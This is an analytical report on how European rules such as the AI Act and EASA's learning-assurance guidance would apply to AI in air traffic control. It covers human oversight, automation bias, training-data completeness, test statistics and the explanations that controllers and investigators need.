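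Remote oversight can satisfy Article 14 if the alerts are reliable, but the controller then depends on the system to detect its own faults. If the software has the wrong altitude for aircraft B and raises no alert, the controller has no reason to look. Under the article, overseers should be able to detect faults, so the controller would need another way to spot them, such as a separate conflict alert that uses different data.

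It is more doubtful that delegated oversight counts as human oversight at all. EASA has some arguments for counting it. Article 14 lets developers build oversight measures into a system, and requires those measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. An independent monitor may also react faster than a person, which matters at the speeds in the example. A and B close on each other at about 10 NM a minute, so they are only about 20 NM apart two minutes before their closest point.

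The article's wording suggests otherwise. It refers to natural persons, and the abilities it lists, such as staying aware of one's own tendency to over-rely on a system, make sense only for people. It also aims oversight particularly at risks that remain after a developer has met the Act's other requirements. An independent monitor is another technical safeguard, and it may have the same gaps as the software it checks if both use the same radar data or the same predicted flight paths.

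Delegated oversight alone is therefore not human oversight as Article 14 of the AI Act describes it. It could be part of human oversight if the monitor reported to a person with the time, information and power to stop the operation. Aviation rules might still require less, because the Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when writing them. Regulators would then be replacing human oversight with a different safeguard, and they ought to judge that safeguard on evidence of how well it works.

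People can also oversee an AI system without watching each clearance. The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes an air traffic control example in which experienced controllers, such as supervisors with technical training, continually test how the AI performs. They compare notes across sectors to find recurring errors and decide in which situations controllers should use it. Such a group might notice that an agent handles climbing traffic badly and withdraw it from that work. The group could not stop a single bad clearance in time, so supervision at the sector would still be needed.

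### Why supervising is hard

All of these arrangements depend on a person who is mostly watching to notice a problem and know what to do. Human-factors specialists have long doubted that this will happen. Controllers know the traffic partly because they scan each flight, make a plan, give clearances and check the result. If software takes over the planning and the clearances, controllers are left only with scanning, and they get little feedback on how well they do it. When an alert comes, they may first have to work out the software's plan.

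Safer software can make it harder for controllers to catch its errors. In an invented example, an agent issues 60 clearances an hour, and one in 10,000 is unsafe. A controller who supervises it for five hours a day will see an unsafe clearance about once in 33 working days. If engineers make the agent a hundred times safer, the same controller will see one about every 15 years. The service becomes much safer, but the controller gets almost no practice at catching errors and has good reason to stop expecting them.

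*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. Automation bias, or over-reliance on the software, accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is a share of the errors and not an error rate, so it does not show that the clinicians did worse with AI than without it. The percentage also should not be applied to controllers, because judging a scan is a different job from watching traffic for an hour. But the software in the study only assisted, as it would at Level 1, so keeping the final decision with a person does not remove the problem of over-reliance.

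EASA (2025) surveyed aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI and found an average acceptance of 4.4 out of 7. About two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one of the eight. Respondents also worried that people would lose skills as AI took over tasks, a concern that controllers' organisations share.

EASA accepts the objection in principle. It told regulators in September that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that people may trust a system too little as well as too much. EASA wants a "clear and workable human role", with training, alerts, a way to override the system and a way to recover. It suggests asking every applicant whether the human's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

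Under Issue 02, the developer has to describe who does what before building anything. This description has to cover situations where the AI does not perform as expected. End-user representatives should take part in planning, design, validation and approval, and the developer should document their involvement. The human-factors chapter of Issue 02 covers explanations, teaming, interface style, and the handling of errors and failures. Waller's slides show that EASA is also moving over-reliance from its ethics assessment to its human-factors guidance.

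These are sensible steps, but a well-documented design process does not prove that a controller will notice a bad clearance. A provider could test that in a simulator by having the agent make an unannounced mistake late in a quiet shift, then recording how many controllers catch it and how quickly. Another answer is to leave controllers some traffic to handle directly, which keeps them practised and attentive. Level 2B allows this, provided the controller does not hand everything over.

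### The Master Plan's levels and dates

The industry's long-term plans go well beyond Level 2. The SESAR Joint Undertaking (SESAR JU) sets them out in the European ATM Master Plan, which guides the modernisation of Europe's air traffic systems. The plan's *Automation roadmap* has its own scale, which names each level after what the human does. The last column here matches the two scales by the wording of their definitions.

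| Master Plan level | Human role | What the human does | Closest EASA level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enhanced decision-maker | Makes every decision, with an overview of the feasible options | 1B |
| 2 | Director | Evaluates the software's best solution, improves it if necessary and has the final say | 1B |
| 3 | Supervisor | Chooses which flights the software guides, and can override it | 2A or 2B |
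| 4 | Safeguarder | Supervises software that runs the operation by itself within set limits | 3A |

The level numbers are easy to confuse. At Level 2 in the Master Plan, the controller approves every solution, whereas at EASA's Level 2 the software may act without waiting for approval. The scales also differ in whether a system's level can change. A Level 4 system in the Master Plan can drop to Level 3 or lower when it nears the limits of what it was designed to handle. EASA would class the same system as 3A throughout, because it classifies a system by the most it can do.

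SESAR JU expects European ATM to still be at Level 0 in 2030, with machine learning gradually being introduced in flow management, air traffic control and airport operations. The target for 2035 is Level 2, with better conflict tools, speech recognition and software that directs controllers' attention. By 2045, certain phases of flight should run at Level 4, and routine messages between machines should have replaced most voice communication.

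The 2035 target is more cautious than it may appear, because EASA's 2023 roadmap mentioned the same year for the first approvals of automated conflict resolution, at Level 2 or 3A on EASA's own scale. Both forecasts could come true if one or two centres introduce such a system while controllers in the rest of Europe still approve every solution.

The 2045 target depends on a safe handover from software to controller, which another part of the roadmap could make harder. SESAR JU expects controllers to cover wider areas, and their competence to be tied to operating the system instead of to the specific sectors on their licences. A future safeguarder might therefore have to take over at a difficult moment in airspace where they have rarely controlled traffic themselves.

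## What evidence of safety would be required?

An authority needs evidence that a system works, in addition to knowing its AI level. For a trained model, EASA looks for much of this evidence in data: the traffic the model was trained on, its results on traffic not used in training, and records of its performance once controllers use it. EASA calls the core of this work learning assurance. Issue 02 of its concept paper describes it most fully.

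### Why tracing code to requirements is not enough

In the usual method, called development assurance, engineers trace code to written requirements and test it against them. In a conventional conflict alert, a line of code implements the requirement to warn below 5 NM by comparing a predicted distance with 5. If the alert fails a test, an engineer can find the faulty line and correct it.

Safety assessors usually don't assign software a failure rate. Hardware fails at random, whereas faulty software repeats the same error whenever the same conditions return. As EASA describes current practice, assessors rely instead on the development process, and assume that a rigorous enough one has made the remaining errors acceptably unlikely.

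Engineers cannot trace a trained model's required behaviour to specific lines of code. They can still trace the program that runs the model, but it mostly multiplies and adds numbers. The model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are numerical values set during training, and no single weight corresponds to the 5 NM requirement. A reviewer could confirm that every line of code is correct and still not know whether the model detects conflicts.

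*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (Werner, 2025) concludes that the older, requirement-driven framework is unsuitable for certifying AI-based systems. EASA's position is a little milder. It keeps requirements and conventional methods for the system as a whole, and adds learning assurance for the part built with machine learning. EASA defines learning assurance as planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The work must also show that the model generalises, meaning that it performs about as well on new data as in development, and is robust, meaning that it copes with adverse conditions.

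### Defining the job and its limits

In an invented example, a provider wants a trained conflict detector for one en-route sector. The model receives the positions, heights, speeds, headings and cleared levels of two aircraft, and predicts how close they will come in the next eight minutes if nobody acts. If it predicts that they will break the separation minimum, the display highlights them. The controller decides what to do, so this is a Level 1A system.

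The developer starts with a concept of operations, EASA's name for the description of who does what and in which situations. Part of this is the operational domain, the conditions in which the whole system has to work. The developer then refines it into an operational design domain (ODD) for the "AI/ML constituent", EASA's term for the model together with the ordinary software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. A short ODD for the detector might look like this:

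| Parameter | Declared range |
|---|---|
| Flight level | 250 to 410 |
| Ground speed | 250 to 600 knots |
| Climb or descent rate | 0 to 4,000 feet per minute |
| Angle between tracks | 0 to 180 degrees |
| Wind | Up to 150 knots |
| Surveillance | A new position at least every 8 seconds |
| Excluded traffic | Military formations, aircraft in an emergency |

A real ODD would be longer, and some ranges would depend on others. For example, few airliners can climb at 4,000 feet per minute near flight level 410, so the developer should not claim that combination without data for it. The ODD may also be narrower than the operational domain. If it excludes emergencies, which happen in every sector, the provider needs a procedure for telling controllers when the detector is not covering a flight.

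*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) describes the ODD as crucial because it guides the choice of data and forms a key part of the developer's safety argument. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's draft Issue 03 treats the two domains together as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer cannot trace a warning to a rule, but can show that the model produced it under conditions the developer had declared and tested. This evidence is weaker than a traceable rule, and its strength depends on how well the developer tested the model under those conditions.

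### What happens when it fails?

The provider next carries out a safety assessment, working out how the detector could fail and how each failure would affect traffic. The detector could miss a conflict, highlight aircraft in no danger, or stop responding. The severity of these effects helps determine the software assurance level (SWAL), which runs from 1, the most demanding, to 4. Suppose the provider arrives at SWAL 3 because controllers still scan the traffic themselves and a conventional short-term alert provides a further check.

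EASA wants an AI system to be at least as safe as an equivalent conventional one. Where the assessment needs numbers, the developer has to estimate how often the model will fail, which is seldom required for ordinary software. EASA suggests choosing performance measures that reflect the hazard, such as the share of real conflicts the detector misses, and turning them into a cautious probability for each kind of failure. It acknowledges that connecting machine-learning statistics with aviation safety analysis this way is difficult and needs more research.

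The developer also has to list the sources of uncertainty and sort them into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as too few examples of steep climbs, and more data can reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as radar noise, and some of it will remain however much data the developer collects.

EASA tells developers to check that the errors of supposedly independent parts are uncorrelated, because a backup model trained on the same recordings may well miss the same conflicts.

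### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw development assurance as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and testing up the right. For machine learning, EASA joins two Vs into a W. The left V covers producing a trained model, and the right V covers turning that model into working software.

| Branch | Work | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Left V, down | Set requirements and the ODD, collect and prepare data, plan the training | Checked requirements and three separate data sets |
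| Left V, up | Test the trained model on data it has not seen | A trained model with measured performance and a full description |
| Right V, down | Convert the model for the computers that will run it | Executable software, which EASA calls the inference model |
| Right V, up | Test the executable version, install it in the wider system and audit the earlier checks | Evidence that the finished constituent meets its requirements |

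Training takes place at the bottom of the left V. The work is less orderly than it looks in the diagram, because developers often go back to collect more data or change the model when results are disappointing, and EASA expects several rounds of this work.

EASA expects the developer to set standards for the data's accuracy, resolution, origin, labelling and protection against corruption, and to keep every processing step reproducible. The developer then divides the data into three sets. Engineers train the model on the training set, compare versions of it on the validation set, and keep the test set back for the final check. If they change the model because of its test results, they may need a new test set, since the old one has influenced the design.

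Reliable labels are particularly hard to obtain for a conflict detector. Recordings contain very few cases of aircraft coming too close, because controllers intervene first. The developer therefore has to calculate what would have happened without the intervention. Any error in that calculation affects both the labels used to train the model and those used to evaluate it.

### A gap in the data

EASA considers data complete when they cover the whole ODD. One method it suggests is to divide the ODD into cells, for example by wind speed and track angle, and count the examples in each.

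Suppose the provider recorded its traffic from April to September. It has hundreds of thousands of examples, but the strongest wind in them is 95 knots, so every cell above that speed is empty, although the ODD specifies good performance up to 150 knots. The strongest high-altitude winds over Europe usually come in winter, so the detector would encounter them within months of entering service.

If the test set came from the same recordings, the detector could score perfectly and still misjudge aircraft in a 140-knot wind. More summer data would not help, but the provider could record a winter's traffic, add simulated examples, or lower the limit in the ODD to 95 knots and switch the detector off on windier days.

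Combinations of conditions are harder to cover. EASA wants the developer to confirm at the end of the process that the performance evaluation covered all pairs of ODD parameters. The detector's six measurable parameters make 15 pairs. But a developer could test strong winds with climbing aircraft, strong winds with nearly head-on tracks, and climbing aircraft on nearly head-on tracks without ever testing all three together. EASA concedes that assessing completeness takes several methods and much expert judgement in each case.

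### How many error-free test cases are enough?

Say the safety assessment allows the detector to miss no more than 1 conflict in 10,000. The developer tests it on n conflicts and it misses none. If the true miss rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim with 95% confidence, the developer needs enough cases to push that chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

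| Miss rate to support | Error-free conflicts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |
| 1 in 10 million | About 30 million |

A single miss would increase the number of conflicts needed to show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 to about 47,400. The 95% figure means a detector with a true miss rate above 1 in 10,000 would pass this test less than 5% of the time.

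The calculation assumes that the test conflicts are a random sample of those the detector will encounter in service, that the labels are right, that the model does not change afterwards, and that the cases are independent. If the radar updates every five seconds, one conflict yields nearly 100 snapshots in eight minutes, but they all show the same event. A developer who counted each snapshot as a separate case could reach 30,000 with little more than 300 conflicts.

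Even if all this holds, the result is an average over all traffic. Suppose 1 conflict in 1,000 involves an unusual combination such as a steep climb in a very strong wind. The test set then contains about 30 such conflicts, and detecting all 30 would support only the claim that the miss rate for that group is below about 9.5%. The detector could meet its overall target and still be unreliable in the few situations where controllers most need help.

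The calculation also leaves out false alarms. A detector that highlighted every pair of aircraft in the sector would pass this test because it would never miss a conflict. The developer therefore needs a limit on unnecessary warnings as well, and trials to find out whether controllers notice and use the correct ones. Other tests and monitoring have to cover how the detector performs outside its ODD or after traffic patterns change.

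### From the trained model to live use

After the model passes these tests, engineers convert it into the software that will run in the control centre. They freeze it, remove the parts needed only for training, change its format and sometimes simplify its arithmetic so that it runs faster. This can change its predictions slightly, which can matter near a threshold. If the threshold is 5 NM and the original model predicts 5.02 NM for a pair of aircraft but the converted one predicts 4.98 NM, only the converted version gives a warning. EASA therefore wants developers to set tolerances beforehand, run the test set through the executable version and explain any differences. They also have to test it with noisy inputs, extreme cases within the ODD and inputs from outside the ODD.

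Once controllers are using the detector, the provider has to keep checking that the assumptions behind the approval still hold. The software needs to recognise inputs outside the ODD, and the provider needs a safe response, such as a message that the detector is unavailable and a return to the conventional tool. Recognising such inputs is fairly easy for wind speed or flight level, but much harder for a model that works from images, because nobody can describe every possible image with a few numerical limits.

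For longer-term problems, EASA expects target values, alert thresholds and fixed review periods. The provider might review the detector every three months and investigate if more than 0.5% of inputs fall outside the ODD. New routes or a new aircraft type could cause drift, where live traffic gradually stops resembling the training data.

### EASA's worked cases from air traffic management

Both ATM examples in Issue 02 come from EUROCONTROL. The better documented one is the model of climb and descent rates. EUROCONTROL needs these rates to predict trajectories for flow management, and it roughly estimates that it computes 300 million trajectories a day. The model is a Level 1A system, and the software around it has to meet SWAL 4.

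EUROCONTROL used flight data from January 2018 to September 2020, along with weather forecasts. After cleaning, about 370 million examples remained. It set aside 5% for testing and used 20% of the rest for validation. EASA gives the size of the test set as 25 million, although 5% of 370 million is 18.5 million; either is large enough for a statistical estimate. The engineers tried about 40 input features, trained the model on 10, and settled on a neural network with six hidden layers, whose sizes imply about 500,000 weights.

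To test the result, EUROCONTROL replayed three days of 2020 traffic with the old calculation and with the new model.

| Day replayed | Average improvement | Improvement in the maximum | Within the period of the model's data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 5.5% | 10.7% | Yes |
| 10 August | 6.1% | 11.0% | Yes |
| 18 December | 4.6% | 8.5% | No |

The model improved on the old method each time, but the gain was smallest in the December replay, the only test that used traffic from after the period the data covered. One day is not enough to show that the model does worse on new traffic, but learning assurance should investigate such a difference. EUROCONTROL also chose the test examples at random. Each flight supplies several examples at different heights, so unless the engineers kept all the examples from a flight together, the model may have trained on one part of a climb and been tested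 on another part of the same climb.

The safety case is sensibly designed, because the surrounding software checks each prediction against set criteria, raises an alarm if the model responds too slowly, and can fall back on the conventional calculation. EUROCONTROL assumed, less convincingly, that the model could not give wrong rates for several flights in a row, because testing would find such faults first. But a learned error can easily repeat, for instance for every aircraft of an unfamiliar type. When EASA published the case, EUROCONTROL still had to investigate how the model handled unknown aircraft types and airports.

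The case for completeness is also weak. It relies on the archive's length and its daily use by thousands of organisations, but the archive's last months fell in the pandemic, when traffic was far from normal. This may be enough for a SWAL 4 tool with a proven fallback, but it would be a poor model for the safety case of a conflict detector.

The arrival-spacing software in EASA's second example calculates how far each aircraft in the landing sequence should be behind the one ahead and marks that position on the controller's screen. EUROCONTROL uses machine learning to refine the calculation. The example shows how responsibility is divided between organisations. EUROCONTROL develops the software library, an approved design organisation builds it into ATM equipment, and the provider must obtain approval for the complete change at its own centre.

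### How the demands grow with risk

EASA's objectives depend on the system's assurance level and its AI level. The assurance level determines whether the developer must meet an objective and, if so, whether an independent check is required. Higher AI levels add objectives, some of which start at Level 1B or 2A, while others apply only at 2B. If the invented provider later allowed its detector to turn aircraft automatically, it would have to meet more objectives even if the SWAL stayed the same.

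Some objectives also become stricter for more critical systems or higher AI levels. A critical system's test data must be fully separate from its training data, while EASA might tolerate a small overlap for a less critical one. Measures to maintain controllers' skills should be more demanding at Level 2B than at Level 2A.

EASA will at first accept supervised learning only at software assurance level (SWAL) 3 or 4, which excludes the most demanding levels, because experience is limited and there are no methods for proving that the hardest objectives have been met. For unsupervised learning, where the training data have no labels, it will accept only SWAL 4. It also forbids developers to lower the assurance level of items inside an AI constituent, so they cannot reduce the requirements that way.

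This limit matters more for ATM agents than any single objective. An agent that issues clearances for a whole sector could put two aircraft on a collision course with little time to correct the error, so a safety assessment might well place it at SWAL 1 or 2. EASA would then reject it at first, however good its test results. A developer could try to reduce the possible harm by giving the agent fewer tasks or having an independent conventional system check every clearance.

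EASA expects developers to add safeguards where evidence about the model is incomplete, such as monitoring its output and switching to a conventional backup, or letting the user turn the function off. These safeguards can make up for gaps in learning assurance or explainability, but they cannot replace any part of the safety assessment. EASA also mentions "licensing" an AI agent as a more distant idea. The comparison is natural in ATM, where controllers earn their licences through training and examination, but a software licence would still need a test that predicts how the software behaves in rare situations.

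### Systems that reason from knowledge

The draft Issue 03 adds assurance for symbolic AI, which EASA also calls logic- and knowledge-based AI. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA distinguishes these systems from traditional rule-based programs because they make inferences that programmers did not code individually.

The evidence changes in much the same way as it does for a trained model. Developers have to show that the knowledge base is correct, complete and representative of the situations the system will encounter, and the left V of the W now covers knowledge and scenarios as well as data. A system with correct rules for separating crossing aircraft but no rule for thunderstorms might resolve a conflict by sending a flight into a storm. Its developers would need to find the missing rule, just as the detector's developers need to find the missing winds.

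Experienced controllers can at least read and dispute such rules, which is not possible with 500,000 weights, but they cannot check every conclusion that might follow when many rules combine. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA accepts this limit for both learning and reasoning systems. The agency aims for "bounded and managed uncertainty" and does not expect exhaustive proof.

### Credit for making aviation safer

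The draft also contains a proposal that could ease the requirements. Certification has traditionally considered the consequences of equipment failure, but not the accidents that equipment prevents. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes a proposed "net safety benefit", under which a dedicated EASA board could lower the required assurance level by one step for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or take a system below a fixed minimum level.

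There is a good argument for this, because keeping a detector out of service for lack of paperwork also reduces safety if it finds many conflicts that controllers would otherwise miss. For ATM, moving from SWAL 2 to SWAL 3 could be decisive if EASA keeps its present limit, but it would also go against the rule in Issue 02 against lowering the level of AI items.

The developer has to prove the benefit before receiving the credit, but much of the proof would come from the same tests that the lower level makes less demanding. The draft partly addresses this with "shadow operations", where a system runs on live traffic without influencing it and its developers collect the results. A shadow trial can show which conflicts the detector would have found. It provides less evidence of how controllers would change their own scanning once they depended on the detector, and such changes could cancel part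 of the benefit. EASA would be wise to base the credit on measured results from operations and to withdraw it if those results do not last.

### The industry standard

EASA leaves many practical details to an industry standard, which EUROCAE's working group WG-114 is writing jointly with committee G-34 of SAE International, a US-based engineering standards body. The European edition will be numbered ED-324. It is a process standard, so it should tell developers what steps to follow and what records to produce when they build safety-related products with AI. In Issue 02, EASA expected such standards to help settle how to define ODD parameters, and expected this group in particular to refine the data quality requirements.

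The standard is not finished. EUROCAE's annual report for 2025, published in June 2026, names ED-324 among the highlights of almost 150 standards under development (EUROCAE, 2026). Until the two bodies publish it and EASA accepts it, developers will still have to argue case by case that their systems are safe. Companies that would have to follow the standard are helping to write it. That should make it workable, but authorities will need to check that it is strict enough.

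### Objections to the framework

The most serious objection concerns the statistics. EASA wants developers to put a limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error rate in development and its error rate in service. One classical formula states that, with probability 1 − δ, the gap G is smaller than

√[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of training examples, and d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the type of model is. Suppose a conflict detector has 500,000 weights and d is also 500,000, an assumption that probably favours the developer. With 10 million training examples and δ at 5%, the formula limits the gap to about 43 percentage points. A detector that was wrong 1% of the time in training could then be wrong 44% of the time in service without contradicting the guarantee. Reducing the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about a million billion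 examples.

EASA admits that for large models such bounds are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of data. It proposes measuring performance on a large separate test set instead, as in the calculation with 29,956 conflicts, where the size of the model does not matter. This works for a modest failure rate, but no provider could collect enough independent conflicts to measure very rare failures. That is a good reason to keep trained models out of the most critical functions for now.

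Some objectives may also be impossible to test as written. One asks the developer to ensure that a system bears "no risk" of creating over-reliance, which no experiment could establish. Others call for stable performance across the whole operational design domain, but the mathematical proof techniques that might demonstrate this have so far worked only around individual inputs. EASA acknowledges that current technology may fall short of some objectives, and that it wrote them partly for future systems. It has also funded research on these gaps through its MLEAP project, which studied practical methods for assessing generalisation, data completeness and robustness. EASA described this work in September as central to making AI assurance practicable. Better methods will help with robustness, but they cannot prove that a system carries no risk of over-reliance, so that objective needs rewording.

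Providers are likely to object first to the cost. For a model that learns from labelled data, Issue 02 lists 46 objectives for requirements, data, training and implementation, not counting those for security, explanations and human factors. A small provider may lack both the data and the specialists to meet them. It could buy a model that another centre already uses, but EASA warns that a model may perform poorly outside the operational design domain it was built for, and requires an assessment before reuse. Each retraining adds work, so a provider might keep an outdated model in service to avoid the expense of replacing it.

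EASA's reply is that its requirements are proportionate. Minor systems have fewer mandatory objectives, and in September EASA added that AI tools may not need their own qualification if someone else fully and independently verifies their output. That could help a company that uses AI to draft software tests, for example. It does little for a conflict detector, because a controller who had time to check every pair of aircraft independently would hardly need one.

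## What must the system explain, and to whom?

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results. A controller needs an explanation that is usable while aircraft are moving, whereas an engineer, a certifying authority or an accident investigator needs much more detail about the system but may have weeks to study it. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper sets separate objectives for these two audiences: operational explainability for controllers, and development and post-operational explainability (here, "development explainability") for the others. These objectives, like the rest of Issue 02, are not binding.

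### What a controller should be able to find out

How much the software must explain to a controller depends on its AI level. At Level 1A, where it only highlights a conflict, EASA asks for nothing beyond normal good interface design. Specific objectives begin at Level 1B, because the controller must then judge a suggestion. At Level 2B, the controller and the software may need to negotiate over a plan. At Level 3A, the controller needs enough information to override the software, while Level 3B has no end user to inform.

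If the trained detector from the previous section could also propose a remedy, it would be a Level 1B system. In the crossing conflict between aircraft A and B, it would highlight the pair seven minutes before their closest point, predict that they will pass 3.3 NM apart, and propose turning B by 5 degrees to increase the separation to 6.8 NM.

| Attribute | What the developer should ensure | For the proposed turn |
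|---|---|---|
| Clarity | The explanation has one obvious meaning | The display highlights both flights and labels each distance |
| Relevance | The controller can use it to judge whether the proposal is appropriate | It gives the predicted distance with and without the turn |
| Level of detail | The detail suits the task, the urgency and the user's experience | Two distances and B's new track, with more on request |
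| Timing | The explanation comes when the controller can use it | It appears with the proposal, before anyone speaks to B's crew |
| Validity | The explanation is correct | The 6.8 NM still holds when the controller accepts |

EASA also lists what a fuller explanation might contain, such as the software's goal, the factors it weighed, any trade-off between safety and cost, and the source of its data. The data source could matter a great deal in air traffic control, because a proposal may be sensible for the altitude the software has on record but dangerous for the aircraft's actual altitude.

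EASA's advice on when to explain is hard to apply to conflicts between aircraft. EASA wants information about short-term actions to come before the action, but accepts that a user in a time-critical situation gains nothing from a real-time explanation. Resolving a conflict is often both short-term and time-critical. Part of EASA's answer is "latent explainability", in which controllers learn in training how the system works and can use that knowledge on duty to interpret its behaviour.

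The level of detail raises a similar difficulty. EASA suggests that users who trust a system may accept shorter explanations, which would save them time. But shorter explanations would also give the least information to the controllers most likely to accept a bad proposal.

Validity may be the hardest attribute of an explanation to prove. A neural network does not produce an explanation with its answer, so developers usually have to generate one separately, and it can be plausible but wrong. EASA suggests ways to meet most of its other objectives for operational explanations, but none for the validity objective.

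These objectives also have little existing law to build on. For the cockpits of large aeroplanes, EASA has a certification specification on designing equipment to prevent and manage human error. It noted in 2024 that Regulation 2017/373 has no equivalent for controllers' equipment. The regulation includes people in the safety assessment of a change, but does not specifically require good human-factors design.

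### What engineers, authorities and investigators need

Development explainability applies at every AI level, including 1A, and the amount required depends mainly on how critical the system is. The developer should list everyone other than the end user who needs explanations, state what expertise they have, and choose suitable methods. Some methods describe the model as a whole, for example by showing which inputs generally influence it most. Others, such as saliency maps, mark the parts of the input that affected a single output.

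EASA treats learning assurance as a precondition for these explanations. If nobody has shown that a model performs reliably, an explanation of how it reached one answer gives little reason to trust the next.

As well as recognising inputs from outside the operational design domain, the system should monitor its own output. EASA wants it to indicate the level of confidence in each result, and to check that this level is high enough and that results stay within their performance limits. Controllers need training in what to do when one of these checks fails, and a warning in time to act if conditions become unsafe.

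The results of the checks go into a recording. The provider uses it to look for unsafe patterns in daily operations, the developer to look for drift and other departures from expected behaviour, and accident investigators to reconstruct what happened. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system itself. It should preserve the order of inputs and outputs and make it possible to identify when communication between the software and its user broke down. EASA says this may require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation. Investigators also need tools to make the stored data readable by people.

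### One alert, explained three times

Suppose the controller is busy when the proposal to turn B appears, and accepts it four minutes later. The aircraft are now three minutes from their closest point, and a 5-degree turn will separate them by only 4.8 NM, just below the minimum. The screen still shows 6.8 NM because the software has not recalculated the figure. The controller issues the clearance, B turns at once, and the two aircraft lose separation.

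The controller needed to know only which flights were involved, how much time remained, and what distance the turn would achieve if B began it now. A diagram of how the network reached its result would have taken time to read and would not have revealed the problem.

The developer needs to know whether the model failed. The records show that wind, speed and track angle were within the operational design domain, that confidence was high, and that both predictions were right when the model made them. The fault lies in the ordinary software around the model, which left an old prediction on the screen, so an engineer who studied only the neural network would have missed it.

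The investigator needs to reconstruct the sequence of events, so the recording has to show when the proposal appeared, what the screen displayed when the controller accepted it, when the controller spoke to the crew and when B turned. Without the screen contents, the log would contain a correct proposal, a late acceptance and a loss of separation, and the delay would look like the whole cause. An official safety investigation aims to prevent future accidents and does not assign responsibility to individuals, but it could still recommend the wrong remedy, such as telling controllers to respond faster.

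### Advice in the controller's own style

Most experiments with controllers have studied the first of these audiences. MAHALO, a SESAR-funded project, tested whether controllers respond better to advice that resembles their own solutions or to advice that comes with more explanation. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom provided usable data. The Italian group averaged 21 years' experience and the Swedish group 16.5. The project summary, *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, reports 36 participants rather than 34 and dates the sessions to between December 2021 and April 2022.

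Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the same people supervised an agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a new heading whenever two aircraft were in conflict. They could accept the heading, adjust it or choose something else. The researchers varied two things:

- Match with the controller's style: the advice followed the individual's own past solutions, the group's typical solutions, or an optimised solution that ignored controllers' preferences.
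- Transparency: the display showed only a line for the new heading, added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, or added both the diagram and a text with the separation the advice aimed for.

Each participant saw all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios, making 18 runs. A single controller produced too little data to train a reliable model, so the researchers built the model behind each controller's personal advice from patterns they found in that controller's solutions. Most controllers did not always solve the same conflict the same way.

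Transparency had no significant overall effect on any measure, including acceptance, agreement, understanding and workload. Responses tended to be slightly less favourable when the display showed more. Matching the controller's style had effects that differed between scenarios. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed more with the optimised advice than with their personal advice, while in one Swedish scenario they preferred both the personal and the group advice to the optimised advice.

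Separation distance explains much of this. The target separation in the optimised advice was about 7 NM in Italy and 10.5 NM in Sweden, and controllers responded better when it was close to the margin they normally used. In the second Italian scenario, with the fullest display, controllers whose habits were close to the optimised advice changed the target separation by a median of 0 NM, compared with 2.57 NM for those with different habits.

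The same could happen with A and B. A controller who prefers a 10 NM margin sees that the proposed turn gives only 6.8 NM, and doubles the turn to 10 degrees. By the usual measure, acceptance of the advice has fallen. But the explanation has worked, because the controller understood the proposal well enough to improve on it by their own standard. Westin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, that better understanding need not bring more agreement.

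In MAHALO, the controllers saw only two traffic pictures, nine times each, and the researchers ran so many statistical tests that a few significant results could be due to chance. The controllers also received no deliberately faulty advice, so the study could not show whether transparency helps them catch mistakes.

*Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) derives guidelines for future systems from these results, and concludes that a system does not need to be transparent as long as it is "doing the right thing". This fits the evidence on what controllers will accept, but it is a poor basis for oversight, because the controller has to find out whether each proposal is right. MAHALO judged advice largely by how well it suited the controller receiving it, and a system that copies a controller's habits may also miss the problems that controller tends to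 miss.

Their advice on when to explain is more useful. They recommend explaining mainly when the controller and the system disagree, and letting controllers choose what to see and when. In urgent situations, they expect the separation that the system's advice aims for to be enough explanation. CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, an EU summary of the project, reports that controllers were open to using the tool but less keen to act on its output without inspecting it first.

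### Experts preferred the plainest display

A second European project, ARTIMATION, compared three ways of presenting a solution to a conflict. The solutions came from a genetic algorithm, which generates many sets of flight paths, keeps mostly the better ones, and combines and alters them over many rounds. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, reports a test of the displays on 21 people. The abstract gives 10 experts and 11 students, but the interview results fit the method section's figures of 11 experts and 10 students. Most of the experts were instructors, and a few were former controllers.

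The "black box" display showed the recommended paths and the instructions to give. The heat map added green areas where each aircraft could safely go and red areas where it would meet a conflict. The storyboard laid out the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and the last possible moment to act. For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one display for up to a minute, drew their own solution and answered questions.

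Participants understood the solution significantly better with the black box than with the storyboard. The richer displays did not help them understand why the algorithm had chosen its solution. In the harder conflicts, the average rating for this was 3.44 out of 5 with all three displays. Participants' trust in the displays did not differ significantly either. In the interviews, all 11 experts preferred the black box, mainly because it was quick to read. Of the ten students, six chose it for future use, three chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard.

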